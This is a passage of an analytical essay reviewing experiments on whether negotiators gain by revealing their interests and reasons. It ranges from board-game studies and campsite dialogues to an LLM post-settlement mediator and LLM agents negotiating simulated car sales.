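Two players each move a piece across a board of 25 coloured squares towards a goal square that the other player can't see. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same colour. Both players start with seven chips, can see each other's chips, and have four minutes to agree on a swap. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each chip left over. A player who falls short loses 15 points for each remaining square.

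Suppose Ana's shortest route crosses a red square and she has no red chip. She asks Ben for one, but he needs it himself. If he knew her goal, he might see a longer route across green squares and offer her green chips that he can spare. The software helps by listing the routes to any goal a player knows about and the chips missing for each. Suggesting another route is a form of reframing, although Ben can do it only by making an offer.

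In the version with questions, a player who receives an offer can ask what the other player's goal is. The other player can reveal the goal or ignore the question and make another offer. Twelve people played this version and ten others played with offers only. Gal and colleagues compared the results on 65 boards that both groups played. "Benefit" in the table is the number of points a player gained compared with having no deal.

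| | Questions allowed | Offers only |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in agreement | 47 of 65 | 38 of 65 |
| Joint benefit, all games | 72 | 62 |
| Joint benefit, 30 boards where someone revealed a goal | 49 | 32 |
| Benefit to the player who revealed | 41 | 23 |
| Benefit to the player who asked | 8 | 9 |

The last three rows compare the games in which someone revealed a goal with games on the same boards where nobody could. Revealing a goal went with a gain of 18 points for the player who did it, at almost no cost to the player who asked. (One table in the paper implies 27 agreements against 18, probably because two of its entries are the wrong way round. The difference is nine games either way.)

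The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Gal and colleagues give p-values of 0.04 for both differences in joint benefit, but their test statistics correspond to about 0.05 and 0.06 in one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement, and about 0.10 and 0.11 in the usual two-sided tests. Sixteen boards led to a deal only with questions, and seven only without. The paper's test for this comparison checks whether the same boards tend to produce deals in both versions, not whether deals are more common in one version. A test designed for matched pairs gives a two-sided p-value between 0.06 and 0.10. All of these tests also treat the games as independent, although the same 22 people played them, so a few generous players in one group could have shifted the averages.

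Players also chose whether to ask and whether to answer. Gal and colleagues argue that revealing goals made the difference, because the two groups had similar joint benefits on boards where nobody revealed a goal. But the groups seem to have bargained differently even on those boards, because they divided the benefits differently. Players who could reach their goal without help gained 19 points in the group that could ask questions and nothing in the other group. Players who needed help gained 49 points in the group that could ask questions and 59 in the other.

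### Who asked, and who gained?

In 51 of the 65 games, only one player needed help. The players who didn't need it did most of the asking, and those who did made most of the revelations. When someone revealed a goal, the players who could manage alone ended up an average of nine points worse off than with no deal, compared with 15 points worse off on the same boards with offers only. Many of them were evidently willing to help a stranger at their own expense, and once they knew the stranger's goal, they knew which chips to give. A car seller who hears why a customer needs a car may be less generous than these players were.

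In the 112 games that Gal and colleagues recorded with questions allowed, players revealed their goals 76% of the times they were asked, and at least one player did so in 43% of the games. Players were more likely to ask when the board allowed few good deals, which suggests they turned to questions when offers alone looked unlikely to work.

Dsouza, Gal and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation*, point out that players of this game could not misreport a goal. Players could therefore believe any answer they received, which is seldom true in a real negotiation. Dsouza and colleagues also used the data to estimate when a program should ask for a goal after the first offer. The program's expected benefit was still negative, at −5.0 points, though slightly better than the −6.4 points for a model of human players. Asking helped the other player more than the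 player who asked.

### Deciding before the first offer

Players in that experiment could wait to see an offer before they discussed goals. In *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games*, Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014) had both players decide at the start, at the same moment, whether to reveal their goals. Each player had two possible goals, and the other player knew both but not which was real. After the decision, one player made an offer, and the other could accept it or make a single counter-offer.

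The 403 participants hid their goal and asked for more chips than they needed in 56% to 65% of games, depending on the board and the player's position. On the board where one player was further from the goal, that player was more likely to reveal it. This makes sense, because a player who needs two chips gains more from saying so than a player who needs one.

Peled and colleagues used the data to build a program that predicted which offers people would accept. Revealing its own goal made no difference to the program's score. It made less generous offers to people who revealed theirs. Its first offer gave them 14 points less than it gave itself, whereas people who had not revealed their goals were offered three points more than the program. People still did better against the program than against each other, with an average benefit of 112 points compared with 91.

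Knowing someone's goal also lets a negotiator work out the smallest offer that would leave that person better off. Peled and colleagues tested a second program, designed on the assumption that people would accept any such offer in the last round. Its offers gave people 25 points on average and the program 215, and people rejected 54% of them. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), an overview of this research, reports that people outperformed programs of this kind. Participants may have been more willing to reject a poor offer because they received a fixed reward, such as course credit, whatever they scored.

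Everyone in this study had the chance to reveal their goals, so it shows how people use that option but not how much difference having it makes. *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, by Peled, Gal and Kraus, has the same limitation, though its players could see the goal and hid their chips instead. In Ruth and Omar's terms, they disclosed what they owned rather than what they wanted it for. Only 17% of the swaps people proposed to each other left no room for a Pareto improvement.

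### The fixed-pie belief

Psychologists had been studying what negotiators tell each other since the 1970s, mostly with a different kind of task. Each participant gets a private chart that shows how many points each outcome is worth, and the pair then negotiates over several issues. Suppose Lena and her employer have three more issues to settle, with these charts:

| Change | Points for Lena | Points for the employer |
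|---|---|---|
| Five extra days of holiday instead of none | +60 | −20 |
| A full moving allowance instead of none | +20 | −60 |
| Starting in May instead of March | +30 | +30 |

If Lena assumes that whatever is good for her is equally bad for the employer, she will expect the employer to care most about the holiday too, and to want her to start in March. If the employer makes the same assumption about her, they may meet halfway on everything, with half the holiday, half the allowance and a start in April. Lena would then get 55 points and the employer would lose 25. With all the holiday, no allowance and a start in May, Lena would get 90 and the employer would gain 10, so each would be 35 points better off.

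Researchers call this assumption the *fixed-pie belief*. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators start with it, and they distinguish two errors that can follow. Lena makes a *fixed-sum error* if she thinks the employer weights the issues as she does, so she doesn't see that she could trade holiday for allowance. She makes an *incompatibility error* if she thinks the employer wants March, so she doesn't see that they agree. The errors appear to be unrelated, so correcting one may leave the other in place.

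Negotiators in Thompson and Hastie's studies did most of their learning about the other side's interests in the first few minutes. Those who learned early earned more than those who learned later, and a substantial number of negotiators never noticed that they and the other side wanted the same thing. Many people don't try to find out, and Zhan and colleagues note that those who see a negotiation as a competition may not want to seek or share this information.

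These negotiators mainly learn each other's priorities. Lena's chart assigns 30 points to a start in May but includes no reason for it. She can tell the employer how much she cares about each issue. She could also make up a reason, but it would not lead to any option that the charts leave out.

### Does exchanging priorities help?

In a 1975 experiment, Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis studied how pairs of negotiators reach agreements that benefit both. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites their work as evidence that exchanging information can raise joint gains, while purely distributive tactics tend to lower them. But negotiators who choose to share information may also be more cooperative in other ways, so it helps to have experiments in which the researcher decides who shares.

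Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, instructed people either to tell the other side about their interests or to ask about the other side's. In one experiment, both negotiators received the same kind of instruction, and in another, only one received any. Telling and asking both gave negotiators a more accurate picture of each other and led to better joint outcomes, even when only one of them did it. Those who gave information did not earn less than the people they gave it to. Lena would only need to say that she cares most about holiday, or ask the employer what matters most to them.

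*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) reports two less encouraging experiments, in which negotiators who revealed their preferences got worse results. Experienced negotiators did far better than novices, particularly when the issues were distributive and a lot of money was at stake. If Lena and her employer were negotiating only over salary, knowing her priorities would not help them find a trade, but the employer could use them to judge how hard to push.

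Negotiators' motives also matter. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) compared pairs who wanted to cooperate with pairs in which each person cared only about their own result. The cooperative pairs exchanged information as they worked toward an agreement, and those that exchanged more understood each other better. The individualistic pairs shared little, and sharing more was not linked to better understanding. People may discount what they hear from someone who is clearly self-interested.

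Understanding the other side does not guarantee a good agreement either. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which pairs could settle on an outcome worse for both than another they could easily have chosen. Lena's start in April would be an example. People who do this usually misjudge the other person's interests, but some do it even after realising that their interests are compatible.

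### From the information to the deal

Negotiators may also share the right information and then fail to use it. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho* describes an experiment with 57 pairs who could create value by splitting up the main issue or adding new ones. All but one pair opened with an offer about price alone. In 54 pairs, the negotiators eventually shared the information they needed to split up the main issue.

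On average, pairs who then split up the issue created $117.50 of value, while the other pairs lost $35.76. Since nearly every pair had shared the key information, sharing it cannot account for much of that difference. Someone still had to see what the information made possible, as Ruth and Omar had to think of the hallway. The researchers did not assign pairs to split up the issue, so the more successful pairs may have been better negotiators.

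Mediators often try to help by encouraging people to talk about their interests. Weir, Ashcraft and colleagues (2020), in *Language effects on bargaining*, tested that advice with 162 students in groups of three. One played the owner of an unsafe dam, one a local resident and one a wildlife agency official. They had to decide what to do about the dam and could pay each other as part of the deal. If they could not agree, the owner decided alone.

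Each group began by picking cards to discuss. Half of the groups got cards that named options, such as repairing the dam or adding a fish ladder, and talked about what they wanted. The others got cards that named reasons, such as protecting property values or making the river accessible to boats, and talked about why. The researchers randomly assigned one type of card to each session. After discussing the cards, the groups could talk freely for up to 20 minutes.

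The reasons made no difference to the joint outcome. The average points for the three roles add up to about 89 in the groups with option cards and 88 in those with reason cards. The option cards helped owners get a larger share, though the owners' raw average was only about a point higher. Weir and colleagues know of no other formal test of whether prompting people to discuss interests causes larger joint gains.

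However, the prompt was mild. Participants with reason cards made an average of 2.1 statements about interests, compared with 1.5 for the others, so the two kinds of conversation were not very different. The experiment was also designed to detect only a medium or large effect, and Weir and colleagues stopped at 27 groups of each kind instead of the planned 30 after seeing how small the difference was. Finally, the groups were choosing among a few set plans for the dam, so if a resident explained that she cared about the view, the group could not design a new dam to preserve it.

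In both kinds of group, people who talked about the group's possible gains or pointed to the pictures of each plan tended to be in groups with higher joint gains. Those who talked about losses or their own interests tended to get larger side payments. A negotiator may therefore have to choose between ways of talking associated with a better deal for everyone and those associated with a larger personal share.

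### Arguing over firewood

People in natural conversation don't separate priorities from reasons. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,030 written negotiations between pairs of people who imagined they were neighbours at a campsite. Each pair had to divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers gave every participant a random order of priority, with five points for each package of the most important item, four for the next and three for the last. Participants then thought of reasons to fit that order, often from their own camping trips.

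In one conversation, a camper who most wanted water, for runs, negotiated with one who most wanted food and liked large fires. The runner admitted to not caring much about fires. The other camper had written beforehand that their group rarely drank water, but told the runner it was "a little important to us too". After they considered a few swaps, the other camper reminded the runner of the remark about fires and offered all the water in return for all the firewood. The runner ended up with three packages of water and one of food, and the other camper got the rest.

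That deal gave the runner 19 points and the other camper 22, while splitting everything evenly would have given each 18. The runner's remark made the trade easier to find, but the other camper also reminded the runner of it when arguing for the firewood. Chawla and colleagues label that reminder as both an attempt to coordinate and an attempt to play down the other side's needs.

The 396 conversations labelled for strategy contain 4,615 messages. People argued from their own needs in 964 messages, for example by saying that they couldn't stand the cold, and from somebody else's needs, such as their children's, in 409. They asked about the other side's preferences in 377 messages and said that they could do without something in only 196. All the participants had watched a training video that recommended discussing preferences, so untrained negotiators might ask even less often.

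Chawla and colleagues class arguments from need as competitive, along with complaints about fairness and attempts to play down the other side's needs. Negotiators who used competitive strategies tended to score fewer points, and so did the pair together. The appeals may not have caused the low scores, because when both campers most want water, they have more reason to plead for it and less to gain from any trade. If their priorities are identical, they score 36 points in total however they divide the packages, whereas the runner and the other camper could have reached 42.

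Reasons can also affect how people feel about a deal. Some participants scored poorly but were satisfied because they thought the other camper had good grounds for claiming the items. A person who gives up the firewood so that a neighbour's children can keep warm may not regard this as losing. But participants made up their reasons to fit the points, which were worth about eight cents each, so some gave up real money to help children the other participant had invented.

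### Unions and employers

Experiments with strangers and small payments may be a poor guide to negotiations between people who must keep working together. Bargaining between unions and employers is the obvious source of field evidence. In the 1990s, many school districts and teachers' unions in the United States tried forms of bargaining that started from each side's interests. An earlier case is the search for savings that kept jobs at Xerox.

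Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, Thomas Kochan and John Calhoun Wells published a national survey of American union and management negotiators in 2001. Managers viewed interest-based bargaining more favourably than union negotiators did. Employers may have gained more from it, or union negotiators may find it harder to show their members what they have won when the two sides present an agreement as a joint solution. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show which explanation is correct or whether the contracts were better than those ordinary bargaining would have produced.

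Comparing the contracts directly would not solve the problem, because the parties choose how to bargain. A school district that trusts its teachers' union is more likely to try the method, and would probably have settled quickly without it. *Increasing Integrative Negotiation in European Organizations Through Trustworthiness and Trust* treats trust as a way to increase integrative bargaining, so trust may explain both the choice of method and the result. A district might instead try the method after a bitter strike, in which case relations may improve simply because they had been unusually bad.

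The issues differ too. Pay, benefits and working hours have long dominated labour negotiations. The parties may leave these to ordinary bargaining and use the interest-based method for matters such as safety, where they have more in common. The method also usually comes with training, an outside facilitator and extra meetings. At Xerox, the company disclosed its reason, but this was only a small part of what the parties did differently. Researchers could get better evidence by finding many unions and employers who want the training and randomly choosing which of them receive it before their next contract.

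### Telling Omar about the mother

Thompson's experiments are good evidence that sharing priorities can cause better agreements, because she decided who would share them. There is no equally direct evidence about reasons. The closest is the board game, where asking about a goal may have helped as well as learning it. A player who asks about another's goal may already be looking for a way to help, and being asked may encourage the other player to make a friendlier offer. Gal and colleagues planned a further experiment in which players would see each other's goals without asking, which would separate the effect of knowing a goal from that of asking about it.

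Researchers could separate the effect of sharing reasons from the effect of sharing priorities by using a negotiation like the piano sale. They would tell some buyers only how much a Friday collection is worth to Ruth, and also tell others about her mother. If more of the buyers who knew about the mother proposed moving the piano into the hallway, knowing the reason would have helped them find a deal that buyers who knew only her priorities were less likely to find.

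## Does revealing interests invite exploitation?

Ruth has a reason not to tell Omar about her mother. If she does, he might suggest moving the piano into the hallway, but he might also realise how badly she wants it gone by Friday and offer her $510. She would be better off accepting than waiting for the dealer, who pays $650 but can't come until the end of the month, because a Friday collection is worth an extra $150 to her.

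In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko describe a dilemma in which both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks exploitation. Each side therefore holds back, even though both would prefer the agreement they could reach by being open.

### An urgent deadline

Their example is a buyer who needs a web domain in time for a product launch. Suppose Priya is opening a bakery and wants to buy its domain name from Karl. The name is worth $5,000 to her if he transfers it before opening day, and $4,400 if he takes the usual two weeks. Karl wants at least $1,000, or $1,100 if he has to hurry. He knows nothing about the bakery and guesses that she would pay at most $3,000. Suppose they settle halfway between the least he would accept and the most he thinks she would pay.

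| What Priya does | Price | Transfer | Priya's gain | Karl's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the deadline secret | $2,000 | Slow | $2,400 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Reveals it before they agree a price | $3,050 | Fast | $1,950 | $1,950 | $3,900 |
| Reveals it after they agree a price | $2,350 | Fast | $2,650 | $1,250 | $3,900 |

If Priya reveals the deadline early, Karl hurries and the total gain rises by $500, but she ends up $450 worse off than if she had kept quiet. She could ask for a fast transfer without giving a reason, though the request would suggest that she is in a hurry. In the last row, they have already signed at $2,000, and she pays him another $350 to hurry, which is halfway between the $100 it costs him and the $600 it is worth to her.

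The danger of revealing an interest depends on what the other party can infer from it about the revealer's reservation price. Karl can infer from Priya's deadline that she would pay far more than he thought. If she mentioned only that she would like to pay by bank transfer, he would learn almost nothing about her limit. In Thompson's experiments, people who shared their priorities did not earn less than the people they told, perhaps because priorities reveal little about when someone would walk away.

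### Pretending to want less

Negotiators can also lie about their interests. The formal results on sharing goals assume that agents tell the truth, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, analysed what agents can gain by lying. Their agents declare their goals simultaneously and then negotiate as if the declarations were true. The *worth* of a goal is the most an agent would spend to achieve it. The agents choose the plan that maximises the product of their apparent gains, which tends to make those gains equal. An agent that seems to have little to gain therefore gets less of the work.

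In one example, two agents rearrange blocks on a table, and picking up a block or putting one down counts as one move. Each agent would need eight moves to reach its goal alone. Together they can achieve both goals in eight moves, but one of them has to make six and the other only two. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the roles. Each then expects to make four moves, four fewer than it would make alone.

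One of the agents wants a black block on top of a grey one. Suppose it claims that it doesn't mind which block is underneath. It could achieve this pretended goal alone in two moves, so it seems to have no reason to make more than two, and the other agent has to make the remaining six. The liar gains 8 − 2 = 6, and the honest agent gains 8 − 6 = 2.

The lie works only because the other agent's own goal happens to require the black block to be on the grey one. Otherwise the liar might have ended up with the wrong block underneath. Priya would run a similar risk if she told Karl she was in no hurry, because he might believe her and take two weeks.

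Agents can also be honest about their goals but understate how much those goals are worth to them. Suppose a joint plan takes 8 units of work and each agent's goal is worth 5 units of work to it. They could do 4 each and gain 1 each. If both claim their goals are worth only 3, they appear willing to do only 6 between them, so there is no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare this to free riding, since each agent hopes the other will do more of the work.

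### What can talk convey?

If Priya tells Karl that she can't pay more than $1,500, he has no reason to believe her, because any buyer would want him to think that. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener can't check them. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much cheap talk can convey when one person has information and another has to act on it. In their model, the informed person reports only a range in which the truth lies, and talk is more informative when the two people's preferences are more alike.

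Suppose Lena's employer wants to give her exactly as much training as she needs, which could be anything from zero to ten weeks. Only Lena knows how much she needs, and she would like one week more than that. If the employer believed exact figures, she would always add a week, so the employer can't trust an exact figure. But Lena can credibly say whether she needs more or less than three weeks. The employer then gives her the middle of the range she reports, which is 1.5 weeks for "less" and 6.5 weeks for "more". If she needs two weeks, she would like three, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she has no reason to exaggerate. If she needs exactly three weeks, she would like four, which is equally far from both.

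If Lena wanted only half a day more training than she needed, she could credibly tell the employer which of up to seven ranges her need fell into. If she wanted three extra weeks, the employer could not rely on anything she said. These figures assume that every amount of training is equally likely to be needed and that both sides mind large errors more than small ones. Talk about price resembles the second case, because Priya always wants to pay less and Karl always wants her to pay more. They can talk more usefully about matters on which they roughly agree.

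### Proof, penalties and small steps

Evidence can protect a listener against lies. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which people can withhold information but not misstate it. The players of Colored Trails could likewise hide their goals but not lie about them. Priya could prove her deadline by showing Karl the bakery's lease. That would protect Karl from a bluff, but it would also give him firm evidence that she will pay more. Proof is more useful to her if the truth strengthens her position, for example if another seller has offered her a similar name for $1,500.

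Penalties can discourage some lies. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider agents who know each other's goals and the cost of achieving each goal alone, but not how much the other agent's goal is worth to it. Their "strict" rule ends the negotiation if both agents declare a worth below the cost of acting alone, while their "tolerant" rule lets it continue.

Neither rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose each agent's goal is worth 5 to it, but acting alone would require spending 8. If both agents honestly declare 5, the strict rule denies them a joint plan in which each would spend only 4. The tolerant rule allows that plan but rewards lying. If one agent honestly declares 5, the other does best to declare 3, the smallest amount that still brings the total to 8. The honest agent then spends 5 and gains nothing, while the liar spends 3 and gains 2. Even agents whose goals are worth more than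 8 to them have a reason to declare only the 8 they would spend acting alone.

Negotiators can also limit their risk by disclosing a little at a time. Priya could tell Karl something minor and see whether he tells her something in return. If he doesn't, she has lost little. This works better for a list of priorities than for a deadline, which is hard to reveal in part.

Another cautious method is to make several offers at once. Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends it for dealing with a reluctant counterpart, because the negotiator need not reveal which offer she prefers. Ruth could offer Omar the piano for $690 on Friday or $840 at the end of the month, which are equally good for her. He would choose Friday, since he would save $150 on the price and pay only $60 for storage. He could guess from the gap between the prices what Friday is worth to her, but he would learn nothing about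 her mother or the dealer and would have no reason to think of the hallway.

### Someone both sides can confide in

Ruth and Omar could each confide in a neutral person who looks for a better deal without repeating what they say. In Först and colleagues' simulations, agents did best when they told a mediator everything. Those agents did not lie, but people might. If Priya expects a mediator to divide the gains equally, she can say that the domain is worth $3,000 to her instead of $5,000. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2010 analysis by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that adding a mediator does not in itself give rational parties a reason to disclose.

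A mediator's proposal can also give away a secret. If the mediator suggests a fast transfer, Karl can guess that Priya is in a hurry, even if the mediator never mentions the bakery.

Yang and Nyarko call a third party of this kind an *information fiduciary*. Legal or technical constraints prevent it from using or disclosing what people tell it in ways that disadvantage them. Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can play this role. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's loyalty to its users conflicts with its duty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely governs people who owe duties to several parties at once. Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker when a program helps two people with a single sale and makes no money from their information.

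### Settle first, improve later

Howard Raiffa, an economist at Harvard Business School, proposed combining a confidential third party with a change in timing. In the procedure he introduced in *Post-settlement settlements* (1985), the parties improve a deal after they have made it:

1. They negotiate in the usual way and reach an agreement.
2. A neutral third party talks to each of them separately about their interests.
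3. The third party proposes a new agreement.
4. The new agreement replaces the old one only if both sides accept it.

In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes a simpler form in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the agreement.

Once Priya and Karl have signed at $2,000, he can't use her deadline to raise that price. He can refuse to hurry, but he then gives up the extra $250 he gains in the last row of the table. In Yang and Nyarko's version, the seller has also been hiding that he wants a quick sale, to avoid looking eager while the price was open, and now he can admit it.

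One objection is that the procedure is just another negotiation, with the first agreement as the fallback. Karl now knows that Priya wants a fast transfer, so he could demand $590 for it and leave her with a gain of only $10. She might therefore hide how much a fast transfer is worth to her, as she hid her deadline before. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge the objection and cite studies in which a better fallback did not make negotiators more open and may have made them less open.

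The objection is right that the parties still have to divide a gain, but Priya risks less by revealing her deadline after they have agreed a price. Revealing it earlier would have cost her $450, whereas now she can turn down any new proposal and keep her $2,400. This protection depends on the first agreement setting a date for Karl to transfer the domain. Without one, he could threaten to take two months unless she pays more. She may also regret her openness if she has to negotiate with him again next year. And if Karl knows there will be a second round, he may keep the fast transfer out of the first so that he can sell it to her later.

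### Does timing change what people reveal?

Onderstal and Yang (2020), in *Cheap-talk Communication in Procurement*, tested the effect of the timing of suppliers' recommendations with 160 students in Guangzhou. In each group of four, one student was a buyer who needed a project built at one of three locations, and the other three were suppliers. Only the suppliers knew which location was best for the buyer. They competed for the contract in an auction in which the price fell until only the winner was left. In some groups, all the suppliers could recommend a location before the auction. In others, only the winner could recommend one, after the auction.

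In one setting, the buyer's best location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, but the suppliers still had a reason to hide this before the auction. Suppose the two most efficient suppliers would have costs of 20 and 30 there, and 40 and 60 at the next location. The more efficient supplier wins at about the price where its rival drops out, so it makes a profit of 10 at the best location and 20 at the next one. After the auction, the price no longer depends on the location, so the winner wants the lowest costs and gains by telling the truth.

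The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Suppliers recommended the buyer's best location 42% of the time before the auction, and winning suppliers did so 94% of the time after it. Buyers earned an average of 218 points when the advice came after the auction and 158 when it came before.

In the other setting, the buyer's best location was the most expensive for the suppliers. Suppliers recommended it 36% of the time before the auction, and winners recommended it only 28% of the time afterward. Onderstal and Yang had expected suppliers in this setting to be honest before the auction, because their costs would differ most at the buyer's best location and the winner's profit would therefore be largest there. But the suppliers revealed hardly anything useful either before or after the auction.

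Agreeing on the price first therefore made suppliers honest only when honesty also saved them money. Priya and Karl are somewhere between the two settings, because both can gain from a fast transfer but disagree about how much she should pay for it.

### Improvements that people turned down

Researchers built post-settlement settlement into negotiation software in the 1990s, with weak results. *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997) describes a test of a program that helped people analyse their preferences and exchange offers. The program seems to have helped during the negotiation itself. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs who used it found an integrative agreement, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email. But Yang and Nyarko report that of the 14 pairs who reached the post-settlement stage with an agreement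 they could improve, six reopened it and only three improved it.

Users of Inspire, a web-based system, negotiated a sale of bicycle parts with four issues and 180 possible agreements. If they settled on an agreement that could be improved without loss to either side, the program showed them up to five better ones. Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, found that only 66 of 318 people with such an agreement tried to improve it. Of those 66, 39% did not choose an efficient agreement, meaning one that could not be improved further without loss to either side. Most users said they found the program's scores very useful, so they were not ignoring them. People who had exchanged more offers were more likely to continue, but how friendly they thought the other person was made no difference.

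Gettinger, Filzmoser and Koeszegi (2016), in *Why can't we settle again?*, studied a larger set of Inspire negotiations. Of 163 pairs with an agreement they could improve, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 ended with a better deal.

Fear of exploitation is only one possible reason for these results. The programs calculated improvements from preferences that people had stated before negotiating. Some of Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said their preferences had since changed, and Inspire did not let users update theirs. People also had to start bargaining again, which some of Rangaswamy and Shell's participants found uncomfortable. Yang and Nyarko designed their experiment to avoid these problems.

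### An interview after the sale

Yang and Nyarko ran their experiment in January 2026 and published it that December. They recruited 344 American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants exchanged messages and could make binding offers with a price and any other terms.

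In the control group, the first agreement was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, interviewed each person privately for three minutes after the first agreement. It could read the agreement and the conversation, but it learned a person's confidential instructions only if that person shared them. It asked about their situation and goals before suggesting terms they might like. The model then used both interviews to write a new proposal, which took effect only if both people accepted it.

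Both accepted the proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs for which the researchers had complete data. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They mainly added terms that the participants had left out:

| Kind of term | Proposals that included it (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Closing date and payment | 70 |
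| How to transfer the domain, and who pays the fees | 65 |
| Additional promises by the parties | 44 |
| Guarantees about the domain, and related assets | 33 |
| Written documentation | 21 |

Only 12 of these 75 pairs had put anything besides a price in their first agreement, and most of those additions just restated the price or who would own the domain. In the control group, 8 of 83 pairs had added something.

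The 319 participants who reached an agreement and completed the survey rated the result from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 |

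All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The difference in satisfaction with the agreement was 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11).

### Were both sides better off?

Yang and Nyarko infer from the acceptances that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. If Priya and Karl both accept a proposal, that is good evidence that neither expects to lose by it. But the participants had no charts showing what each term was worth to them, so nobody can check whether those expectations were right. Inspire's users did have scores, which is one reason not to compare their 21 improvements out of 163 directly with the 65 acceptances out of 75. Yang and Nyarko's participants also never had to carry out the terms, so someone playing the seller could promise to transfer a domain within a day without having to find the time to do it.

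The payment scheme may have encouraged people to accept. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the whole agreement was for them, "including price and other terms", so they might have expected a longer list of terms to earn a larger bonus. The researchers also told participants that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus. Buyers still had reason to want a low price and sellers a high one, but the instruction probably made sharing information feel less risky.

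The higher satisfaction has other possible explanations. Only the treatment group had interviews, and some of its members may simply have enjoyed the attention. The researchers had also told them before the negotiation that an AI system would look for "win-win improvements", which may have led them to expect a better deal. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge both problems. Ratings for clarity hardly changed, which is some evidence that people weren't just rating everything higher, but those ratings were already close to the maximum.

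Participants did not agree to everything the model raised. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 of the 105 people who took a clear or mixed position wanted it. The interviews therefore seem to have helped the model leave out some unwanted terms.

The unchanged prices fit the idea that information stops giving leverage after a deal. But the model wrote the proposals, so they don't show what a seller would have demanded after learning the buyer's deadline. The study also didn't compare interviews held before a deal with interviews held after one, or private interviews with open conversation, so it can't separate the effects of timing and confidentiality. Most domain sales need many of the added terms, such as a closing date and who pays the transfer fee, so a standard checklist might have led the participants to add them without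 anyone revealing a secret.

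## Can language models turn knowledge of interests into better deals?

To reach the deal over the hallway, a language model negotiating for Omar would need three abilities. It would have to work out that Ruth cares about Friday, and ideally why. It would have to use this in its offers, for example by conceding the date only in return for a lower price. It would also have to think of the hallway, which was not on the list of issues. Most tests of language models cover only the first two, and a model can be good at one but poor at the other.

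### A car with ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues studied both in simulated car sales. Two copies of the same model played the buyer and the seller, who had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date, trade-in allowance, colour and warranty. Each side had its own random weights for the terms, which determined how it scored every contract, from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). The researchers ran the main experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

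Some agents received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. It came with advice on how to exploit them, such as never giving the other side something it wants for free. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, with these results for Qwen3-235B:

| Who saw the other side's preferences | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
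|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's score rose by 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance, and the seller's fell by 0.044, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, with a change of +0.070 for the buyer and −0.016 for the seller. The scores seem to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, their combined average falls from about 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller is informed.

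The agents often knew what the other side wanted. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract the agents' beliefs about this from their written reasoning. Informed agents, whose instructions listed the other side's preferences, were right about 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is better evidence that agents can infer preferences, because the informed agents had been given the answers.

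The agents had more trouble using what they knew. When they moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities. When the buyer and seller preferred different options for a feature such as the warranty or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred vehicle or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

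The instructions may have encouraged this. They told every agent that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable.

The list also gave only the approximate weights of terms already under discussion. A seller could learn that fast delivery was critical to the buyer, but not that the buyer's old car had broken down. The seller therefore had no particular reason to think of lending the buyer a car until the new one arrived.

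### Opening prices and forced trades

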